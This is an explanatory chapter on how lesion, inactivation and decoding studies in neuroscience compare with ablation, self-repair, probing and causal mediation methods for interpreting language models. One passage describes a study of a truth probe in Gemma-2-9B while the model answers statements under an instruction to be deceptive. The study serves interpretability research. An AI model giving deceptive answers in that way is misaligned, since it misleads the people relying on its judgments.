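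To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC in freely moving birds. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds first sang a little more than an hour after the damage. Some of these songs were badly distorted, and even during the better ones HVC's activity differed sharply from its normal pattern. By the second day the song had reliably returned, and by the third HVC's activity pattern differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

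A computer model shows one way HVC might recover. In the model, HVC is a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, and input from Nif helps every group reach its firing threshold. Without this input, many neurons don't reach the threshold, so the chain runs slowly and often stops before the end. If each neuron then becomes more excitable whenever it has fired too little, the chain gradually works again. This self-adjustment is called *homeostatic regulation*, and it needs no practice. As the model predicted, the real birds' songs slowed down and broke off early before recovering.

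Otchy and colleagues apply the embryologists' distinction from the last section to these circuits. They call a circuit permissive if a behaviour currently needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. By these definitions, Nif and the motor cortex are permissive for these skills, but they may be instructive for other behaviour. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence, and Nif supplies HVC with the sounds that a young bird has to imitate.

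### Can recovery identify a supporting part?

An animal may recover from a permanent lesion because the missing area only supported the behaviour, or because other circuits took over an instructive job that the area used to do. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, therefore doubt that recovery is a safe sign of a permissive role, though they note that it has been proposed as a hallmark of one. Otchy and colleagues addressed this objection by keeping their animals from practising. The rats had no practice between surgery and a test days later, and the birds did not sing for the first two days. The skills still came back in their individual form, which relearning can hardly explain.

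Later experiments on zebra finches show why the objection still matters elsewhere. Researchers permanently muted the inhibitory neurons of HVC with a virus that makes them produce part of the tetanus toxin, which blocks the release of their chemical signals. Within ten days the song bore no resemblance to the original. After 40 to 70 days of degraded singing, the original song re-emerged, even though neurons in HVC still fired less than in untreated birds and neurons in RA, the next nucleus along, fired more. Destroying a nucleus that young birds need to learn their song did not prevent the recovery.

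In an earlier experiment, the same researchers muted a large fraction of the excitatory neurons that carry signals from HVC to the rest of the song system, and the birds regained their song within about two weeks. Neurons with that role are unlikely to provide only support, so recovery alone does not show that the lost cells were housekeeping.

The timing of the disruption therefore matters. According to Slonina and colleagues, light-based silencing can act within milliseconds, engineered receptors within minutes, and cooling within several minutes, while the effects of drugs last from minutes to days and lesions are permanent. Quick methods give the brain less time to compensate, but they also disrupt downstream areas before those areas have adjusted. Slow methods give downstream areas time to adjust, but they also give the brain more time to compensate. Using both on the same skill, as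 Otchy and colleagues did, is more informative than using either alone.

The effect of removing a part also depends on the task, because an animal may have another way to solve it. Slonina and colleagues give the example of telling a rising tone from a falling one. Animals without auditory cortex do very badly when both tones sweep through exactly the same frequencies, but are only mildly impaired when the frequencies partly overlap, because the first or last frequency is then enough to identify the tone. Rewarding correct answers during silencing can teach an animal such a shortcut. Neighbouring areas can also hide each other's contribution. In one experiment on locating sounds, silencing either the primary auditory cortex or the adjacent dorsal zone alone did much less harm than silencing both.

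### Replacing a part's output in a language model

A researcher who ablates part of a language model has to choose what to put in its place, because later layers still need an input. A neuroscientist using a drug cannot make this choice. The replacement can be zero (*zero ablation*), the part's average output over a set of inputs (*mean ablation*) or its output on another input picked at random (*resample ablation*). A newer method, *optimal ablation*, uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

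Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Their constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the normal model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with part $A$ held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. In practice a computer finds $a^{*}$ by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step.

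A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. One part outputs 6 when the correct answer is yes and 4 when it is no. A weaker cue elsewhere in the model adds 0.5 for yes and subtracts 0.5 for no, but it is right only 70% of the time. The model adds the two and answers yes if the total is above 5. The weaker cue is too small to change the answer, so the model is always right.

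Under mean ablation, the part outputs 5 on every question, so the answer depends only on the weak cue and accuracy falls to 70%. Under zero ablation, the total is at most 0.5, so the model always answers no and is right half the time. Resample ablation also gives 50%, because the part now outputs the answer to some other question, which outweighs the weak cue. The best constant is anything from just above 4.5 up to 5.5, which makes the answer depend only on the weak cue and gives 70%.

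If we replace the part with one that outputs 5 on every question, the new part carries no information, and the model relies on the weak cue from the start.

| | Part outputs 5 ± 1 | Part always outputs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 70% |
| Mean ablation | 70% | 70% |
| Optimal ablation | 70% | 70% |
| Resample ablation | 50% | 70% |
| Zero ablation | 50% | 50% |

Zero-ablating the constant part lowers performance by 20 percentage points, although the part's output has zero mutual information with the answer. Treating that loss as a measure of information would mean mistaking a constant support for a computing part. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, so it cannot show that the model needs it. Using both methods can separate the roles, because a part that the model can lose under mean ablation but not under zero ablation is probably supplying a steady level.

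This works well here because the model only adds numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. In a real model, the mean can be a value that never occurs. The informative part above outputs only 4 or 6, never the mean of 5, and if a later layer responded abnormally to 5, that would cause further damage.

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing*, which is inserting a value that makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers into states that did not occur in training. In the example, deletion accounts for 30 points of the informative part's loss, and zero and resample ablation add another 20 by spoofing. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the optimal constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average harm of a mixture cannot be lower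 than the harm of its best member. The optimal constant also removes all information about the input, so any extra harm from another method must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured this extra harm in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a task in which the model completes a sentence with a name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much harm as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a method that disturbs the model less, because it takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. The correlation with that ranking was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

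*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes attempts to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Removing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers out of their normal range, so the procedure keeps some parts only because they prevent that disturbance. Optimal ablation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because there may be no replacement value that is neutral for a later layer.

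### Backup heads and counterweights

The name-completion task was also where researchers first saw something like compensation in a language model. Wang and colleagues in 2022 gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model correctly completes with "John". They traced the behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output. When they ablated the name movers, the model often still produced "John". Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had begun to copy the name, and heads that normally work against the name movers did so less strongly.

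Researchers call this *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues found it across whole layers in DeepMind's Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed some of it to layer normalisation, which scales up what remains when a large contribution disappears, and some to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

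Whatever its cause, self-repair means that removing one part at a time can understate what each part does. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives an example from Pythia-14M, a very small language model with public snapshots from its training. Two of the model's attention heads attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. After 2,000 training steps, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing only one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both. Two parts may therefore be better able to stand in for each other at some stages of training than at others, much as the dorsal zone can cover for the primary auditory cortex in one task but not in another.

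Recent measurements suggest that much of what is called self-repair involves no repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four open models from 2024, versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the verdict.

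They did not simply delete the core. They varied its signal by a dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the core's normal value, $0$ is the midpoint between its values on the two partner statements, and $-1$ is its value on the partner. At each dose they measured how much another component $r$, further along in the model, contributed to the correct verdict. If $r$ is a true backup that switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat at first and rise only when the core's signal has become weak enough. What they found was close to a straight line,

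$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. It opposes the core, and does so less as the core weakens. Suppose the core adds 4 to the score of the correct answer and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. If the core's signal disappears, both contributions go to 0, so the total falls by 3 even though the core was contributing 4. The counterweight's contribution has risen by 1, which looks like help, but it rose only because there was no longer a signal to oppose.

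Of 81 components the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 worked in the same direction as the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, then tested them at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. One Gemma neuron lowered the score of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the normal model and raised it by 3.9 once the core's signal was reversed far enough. Layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked. When they returned to name completion in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

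The dose scale also explains the earlier table. For the part that outputs 6 for yes and 4 for no, replacing its output with a value $v$ on a yes-question is a dose of $v-5$. Mean ablation is a dose of 0, and resample ablation is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Zero ablation is a dose of $-5$, five times the strength of a normal "no". Experiments that seemed to measure the same removal therefore disturbed the model by very different amounts, which may be one reason self-repair looked so noisy.

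Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and one position in the text, and they picked components whose output visibly favoured words such as "true" or "wrong". The proportion of counterweights among all components could be quite different. Their results also do not rule out real backups. A component with a large positive $\mathrm{own}_r$ carries the verdict when the core is neutral, using information that reaches it by another route.

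Parts often oppose each other even when nobody ablates anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The opposition between neighbours was absent early in training and grew as training went on. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

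This supports the signs of deletion that Elhage and colleagues saw in 2021, and it further complicates ablation. Removing a layer also removes what the next layer would have corrected, so the final output changes by less than the layer contributed. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, the corrections are computation rather than memory management, but the vectors' opposite directions alone are not enough to confirm this. GPT-2 is one of the two model families without the effect, so layer-by-layer correction cannot explain the backup heads found there. All the models in both studies are older and much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

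### How far the two fields' problems match

Muscimol most resembles zero ablation. It removes a region's steady output along with any signal, and it cannot hold neurons at their average rate. HVC without Nif is much like the yes-or-no model after zero ablation of the constant part. Each has a threshold suited to an input that no longer arrives. In both cases the failure occurs downstream, in a circuit that still has all the information it had before.

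But HVC adjusts after a lesion. If the threshold in the example dropped from 5 to 0 after the loss of the constant part, accuracy would rise from 50% back to its original 70%. If the lost part had carried the strong cue, the same adjustment would also bring accuracy to 70%, but that would be 30 points below the original level. A permanent lesion, tested after the brain has readjusted but before the animal can relearn the task, therefore comes close to a mean ablation. Language models keep their weights fixed while they run, so they do not readjust, and the researcher has to supply a suitable average instead.

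Compensation and self-repair also differ in when they happen. Jeurissen's monkeys lost their bias over about half an hour and a few hundred trials, so something in their brains must have changed after the injection. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, so training had already put the necessary connections in place. A neuroscientist can detect an area's contribution by testing early, as Jeurissen and colleagues did with the first 100 trials, but a language model has no such early period. Researchers can vary the dose or remove suspected substitutes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

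## If information can be read from a part, does the system use it?

Not necessarily, because a part can hold a perfect copy of the input and send it nowhere. Suppose a light appears on a monkey's left or right equally often, and the monkey always presses the button on that side. One neuron, D, drives the press. Another neuron, K, receives the same signal about the light but affects no other cell. An experimenter who records K can tell where the light was and which button the monkey pressed, so K carries one full bit about each. But if the experimenter makes K fire on trials picked at random, the monkey presses exactly as before. Writing $X$ for the light and $Y$ for the press,

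$$I(X;K) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(K;Y) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(\hat{K};Y) = 0.$$

K does not compute the press, because changing K does not change the press. In a recording, however, K looks exactly like D. The recordings from area LIP predicted monkeys' choices well, but they likewise cannot show on their own whether LIP computes those choices.

### Decoding

Neuroscientists call reading a variable from neural activity *decoding*. To decode the side of a light, an experimenter records a brain area over a few hundred trials and counts each neuron's spikes in a fixed time window. Each trial then consists of a list of counts, $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and a label, left or right. The experimenter fits a predictor to most of the trials. A common choice is logistic regression,

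$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n)}},$$

where a computer chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

Accuracy on those same trials means little, because with more neurons than trials, a predictor of this kind can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The experimenter therefore tests it on trials it has not seen, often by splitting the data into five parts and holding out each part in turn. Even then, 54% correct could be luck, so the experimenter repeats the whole procedure many times with labels that have no connection to the activity and checks how often the accuracy is at least as high. The accuracies from these repeats form the *null distribution*.

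Choice probability, which Katz and colleagues measured in MT and LIP, needs only one neuron and no fitting. The experimenter takes trials with the same stimulus, ideally an ambiguous one such as dots with no overall direction, and sorts the neuron's spike counts by what the monkey chose. Let $r_+$ be the count on a random trial on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, and $r_-$ the count on a random trial with the other choice. Then

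$$CP = P(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_+ = r_-).$$

Suppose the counts are 12, 15 and 18 for the preferred choice and 9, 12 and 14 for the other. The preferred count is higher in seven of the nine possible pairs and equal in one. A tie counts as half, so the choice probability is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

A high value does not mean that the neuron feeds the decision. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, analyse a model in which the monkey chooses one side whenever a decision variable $d$ exceeds a threshold. If the two choices are equally common and the correlations are weak, the choice probability of neuron $i$ is

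$$CP_i \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\pi}\,\mathrm{corr}(r_i, d).$$

A neuron's score depends only on its correlation with $d$, whatever the source of that correlation. The neuron may contribute to $d$, share random fluctuations with neurons that do, or receive feedback from the decision. A neuron with a correlation of 0.2 would score about 0.59 even if it contributed nothing to $d$. That is higher than the average of 0.54 in MT, even though silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by two thirds.

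### A map of the whole mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded from most of the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes 621,733 neurons that 12 laboratories recorded in 139 mice, using 699 insertions of a fine multi-electrode probe. That count includes clusters of cells that the software could not separate. The recordings cover 279 areas, about 95% of the brain's volume (International Brain Laboratory, *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time*, 2025). After strict quality checks, the main analyses used 62,857 neurons in 201 regions.

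In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch varied from high contrast to invisible. After the first 90 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then mostly on the other side. The mice learned this pattern and earned a reward on 59% of trials when the patch was invisible.

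Angelaki and colleagues decoded each variable separately in each region. They also tested single neurons by comparing trials that differed in only one variable, such as the side of the patch.

| Variable | Time window | Regions with successful decoding, out of 201 | Regions with single-neuron effects, other variables constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 100 ms after it appeared | 40 | 19 |
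| Choice | 100 ms before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or error | 200 ms after feedback | 198 | 193 |
| Wheel speed | from 200 ms before to 1 s after movement began | 163 | not tested |

The two columns differ partly because the variables are correlated. During a block, a decoder could name the side of the patch correctly on 80% of trials using a region that carried only the identity of the block. The single-neuron test removes this confound, but it also misses signals that are weak in each neuron and spread across many. Another analysis, which pooled neurons from all the mice and also controlled for the other variables, found signals about the patch in 104 regions. The number of regions counted as representing the stimulus therefore ranges from 19 to 104, depending on the method.

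Slow drift can also make unrelated things appear to correlate. An electrode may shift slightly during a session, causing its spike counts to rise over several hundred trials. The side of the patch also follows a slow pattern because of the blocks. Two slow series often correlate by accident, and shuffling the labels would not reveal the problem, because it removes their slow pattern.

Angelaki and colleagues therefore built a different null distribution for each kind of variable. For the stimulus, they generated 200 new trial sequences by the same rules as the real one and tried to decode those from the recorded activity. For choice and feedback, they fitted a model of decision-making to each session and used it to simulate responses to such sequences. For wheel movement, they used recordings of the wheel from other sessions, mostly with other mice. They counted decoding as successful only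 if it worked better on the real data than on these substitutes. The check made a difference for wheel speed, since the activity also predicted speeds from other sessions fairly well, apparently because speed follows much the same course in every turn.

The map provides limited evidence about causation. The choice signals cannot be sensations from turning the wheel, because the analysis stopped before the wheel moved. But as Angelaki and colleagues mention, they could be copies of the movement command, sent by motor areas to other parts of the brain. They also write that the data could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to forming and carrying out a decision. The feedback signals may mostly reflect licking, since a mouse licks when it gets water.

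They do claim that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour. That seems too strong. If a few regions made the choice and sent copies of it everywhere, a decoder would also find it in 172 regions. The map shows where the choice can be decoded before the movement, so experimenters can use it to decide where to intervene next, but many of those regions could be like K.

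### Intersection information

An animal's mistakes help to separate the neural signals it uses from those it ignores. If a neuron's signal guides the animal's choices, the animal should choose wrongly more often when that signal is misleading. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* to redefine the neural code as the features of neural activity that both carry sensory information and guide the animal's behaviour.

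Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, turned the idea into a quantity in bits, called *intersection information*. It uses the stimulus $S$, the neural response $R$ and the choice $C$ on each trial. They start from the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, meaning what one could learn about the choice from either of them alone:

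$$SI(C:\{S;R\}) = \max_{q}\,\big[\,I_q(S;R) - I_q(S;R \mid C)\,\big].$$

The maximum is taken over every joint distribution $q$ of the three variables that keeps the observed relations between stimulus and choice and between response and choice. The difference in brackets is the part of the link between $S$ and $R$ that disappears once the choice is known.

This quantity can be positive even when the response is unrelated to the stimulus. Pica and colleagues therefore calculate a counterpart, the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and take the smaller value:

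$$I_{II}(S;R;C) = \min\big\{SI(C:\{S;R\}),\; SI(S:\{R;C\})\big\}.$$

The result cannot exceed the information between stimulus and response, between response and choice, or between stimulus and choice. It can be zero even when all three are positive. Suppose the timing of a neuron's spikes depends on the stimulus but does not affect the choice, while its firing rate reflects a habit of turning left and does affect the choice. The neuron then carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but the two kinds of information are different.

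Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in the touch cortex of rats that judged textures with their whiskers. The rats were right 77% of the time. The precise timing of spikes and the firing rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, averaging 0.009 and 0.0085 bits, but the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 for rate. By this measure, about 80% of the texture information in the timing also informed the choice, as did about 30% of that in the rate. In mice that judged whether a sound came from the left or right, the corresponding proportion was 24% in auditory cortex and 73% in posterior parietal cortex.

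The same approach can separate a change in what a brain area encodes from a change in how the rest of the brain uses that information. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* examined people whose final estimates depended on whether new evidence agreed with a choice they had just made. Their dorsal visual cortex did not carry significantly more information about evidence that agreed than about evidence that disagreed, so the bias seems to come from how later stages use the evidence.

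But intersection information is still a measure of correlation, as Pica and colleagues acknowledge, so even the useless neuron K can score high. If K copies the light perfectly and the monkey is always right, K scores one full bit. If the monkey makes mistakes on 20% of trials, K still scores 0.28 bits, which is all the information that the light carries about the press. The monkey's mistakes help only if they follow errors in the recorded signal. Because the measure is correlational, the high proportion in the mice's parietal cortex could mean either that the area turns sounds into choices or that it receives a copy of the choice from elsewhere.

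A part with zero intersection information can still be involved in a behavior, although Pica and colleagues say that features with none cannot contribute to performance. In the earlier example, a cue tells the monkey whether to press on the same side as the light or on the opposite side. The neurons that carry the cue have zero intersection information when scored alone, even though the press depends on them. Their involvement is detected only when the experimenter scores them together with the neurons that carry the side of the light. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to choose candidates and then intervening on them.

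### Probes in language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability decode from language models in much the same way, and they call the predictor a *probe*. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, they run it on labelled sentences, save the residual stream at one layer, and train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the saved vectors. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far each vector lies along it.

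Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something correlated with the intended property, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. Later layers may never use the property. And a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise, even when the states do not contain the information.

Hewitt and Liang addressed the flexibility of probes in 2019 with *control tasks*. They gave each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always have label 3 and "run" label 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorising.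 A control task can therefore show that a probe has learned too much by itself, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the property.

### Why raw information cannot locate the computing

One might hope to find where a network computes something by measuring the information at every layer and looking for a rise. With mutual information this cannot work. Suppose an input $X$ determines the state $H_1$ of one layer, and the next layer's state $H_2$ depends only on $H_1$. The *data-processing inequality* then holds:

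$$I(X;H_2) \le I(X;H_1).$$

Anyone who has $H_1$ learns nothing more about the input by also seeing $H_2$, because everything $H_2$ contains about the input came through $H_1$. The same holds for any property of the input. For example, a photograph's pixels carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any later layer of a network that classifies it. By this measure, no layer would be a better place to look for cat recognition than the pixels, which the network has not yet processed.

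The inequality applies to a layer's whole state. A single position can gain information from other positions through attention, as "is" does in "The capital of France is". A rise at one position therefore shows that information has arrived there, but the model may only have moved it from other positions.

Xu and colleagues replied to this problem in 2020 with *usable information*, which counts only what a limited family of predictors can extract. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the family, $R$ the activity and $Y$ the property of interest, then

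$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid R)\big].$$

The last term is the average surprise, or negative log probability, of the correct answers under the best predictor in the family. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that are not given the activity. If the family contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

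Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a system processes its input. In the earlier example of the monkey with the cue, the side of the light and the cue together determine the correct button, so the input carries one bit about it. But the best logistic regression on those two variables assigns each button a probability of one half on every trial, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer contains a unit that is active when the monkey should press left, a logistic regression on that layer extracts the full bit. The rise from 0 to 1 bit shows that the network has done part of the computation between the input and that layer.

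The answer depends on the family of predictors chosen, which should match what the next stage of the system can extract. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice for transformers, whose heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, but a rougher one for neurons. Even then, the system may not use information that it could extract. K, for example, holds a bit that a linear predictor can extract.

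Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions, within one network, between what could be decoded from a token and what affected the network's answer. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count between one and ten shapes. The network computes its answer from an extra token called CLS. At each layer, Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. They also copied a token's activity from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed.

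In the last layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from a token that covered a shape, but replacing that token's activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same tokens were much less accurate, yet copying one of these tokens from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Probes on the CLS token were already more than 90% accurate in the middle layers, but replacing its activity affected the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later signals overwrote the change. In the last layers, the shape tokens held the count after the network had finished taking information from them, much like K.

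So a weak probe does not show that a token has no effect on the answer. The middle-layer tokens did influence it, but imprecisely. With three or four shapes on the screen, the copied activity often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it.

Language models can also fail to use an answer that a probe can extract. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to report a value from its prompt and gave the wrong one. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct value on 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for questions about which of two events causes the other. The model's state contains the direction of causation, but its yes-or-no answer fails to express it.

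### Changing what a probe reads

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues published a test called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction it used from the model's internal state, and measured how much worse the model became at its normal task. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ the state, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

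How well a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model suffered from losing it.

Deleting one direction often leaves much of a feature behind. Suppose a model stores the same feature in two coordinates, one clean and one somewhat noisy. The best probe relies mostly on the clean coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the noisy copy, which the model may switch to or may have used all along. Elazar and colleagues dealt with this by training new probes and deleting their directions until a linear probe could no longer find the feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that experiments which delete a single direction cannot show whether the model needs the feature, whatever the outcome. It recommends training a fresh probe on the altered states before interpreting the result.

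Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found clear evidence that a model uses information a probe can read from it. Singh trained a one-layer transformer on strings of brackets to predict which brackets could legally come next, which requires tracking how many brackets of each kind are still open. A linear probe could read these counts. Deleting the probe's main direction reduced the share of strings the model handled without error to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.

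This shows that the output depends on the deleted direction, but Singh altered only the final state, just before the output layer. A closing bracket is legal exactly when at least one bracket of its kind is open. A direction that separates "none open" from "some open" is therefore close to the answer, and deleting it reveals little about how the network counts. To learn how it counts, one would have to alter the state earlier and let the network continue from there.

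Negative results are harder to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Probes could read many task variables from its internal states, but deleting the probes' directions had about as little effect as deleting random ones. Replacing a whole state had a much larger effect. The network may still use those variables, because the probes may have found the wrong directions.

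Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how that happens. They analyse probes for numerical variables and divide the model's activity into uncorrelated directions. An ordinary least-squares probe gives each direction the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activity along it. If the activity hardly varies along some direction, the divisor is tiny, and even an accidental covariance produces a large weight. Take a target with a variance of 1. A useful direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and no true connection to the target will typically show a covariance of about 0.0001 in 8,000 examples, purely by chance, and so gets a weight of about 1.

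*Ridge regression* prevents this by penalising large weights, which in effect adds a constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.01, the useful direction keeps nearly all its weight, while the accidental one drops to about 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They trained probes to predict the person's birth year from the model's state at the end of the name. Then they took two people, changed the model's state for one along the probe's direction to match its state for the other, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. For comparison, they used *distributed alignment search* to look directly for the direction that best shifted the prediction, regardless of how well a probe could read the year from it.

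| Direction | Share of variation in birth year explained | Typical error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 93% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe | 75% | 2.7 decades |
| Distributed alignment search | 31% | 2.5 decades |

Without any change to the state, the error was also 3.7 decades, so the swap along the ordinary probe's direction had practically no effect. The most accurate probe was therefore the least effective for intervening. Part of its 93% must be overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the same 8,000 names used to train them. But the pattern also appeared in a small transformer for which they had every possible input up to a certain length, so there was no sampling error. There the ordinary probe read its target with about 40 times less error than the ridge probe, but its error after an intervention was about 110 times greater.

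The strength of the ridge penalty was chosen by how well the probe's direction changed the output, so the ridge probe had already been selected partly for its causal effect. This is sensible, but it means that the penalty alone does not guarantee a direction the model uses. Even the best direction left an error of 25 years, which suggests that much of what determines the predicted year lies outside any single direction at that layer.

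A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. The model judged statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They split its internal state using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

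They then removed equally large sets of features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. Most of the changes went in one direction. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from true to false and 4 from false to true.

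The comparison favored the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues had picked them partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for those that mattered mainly to the probe, with random features still at 1%. So the features that mattered mainly to the probe did affect the answer, unlike idle copies such as K, though less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

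## What does causal mediation add?

A probe can show that a part's activity depends on the input, and an ablation can show that the output depends on the part. A part may meet both conditions without carrying anything from input to output, like the imaginary worm neuron that responds to touch only in hungry worms and affects the retreat only in well-fed ones. *Causal mediation analysis* tests the two conditions together. The experimenter keeps the input the same, gives the part the value it would have had on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. In a hungry worm, this changes the neuron's activity but not the retreat. In a well-fed worm, it changes neither, because the neuron's activity is the same with or without a touch. The measured effect is therefore correctly zero in both worms.

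### Total, direct and indirect effects

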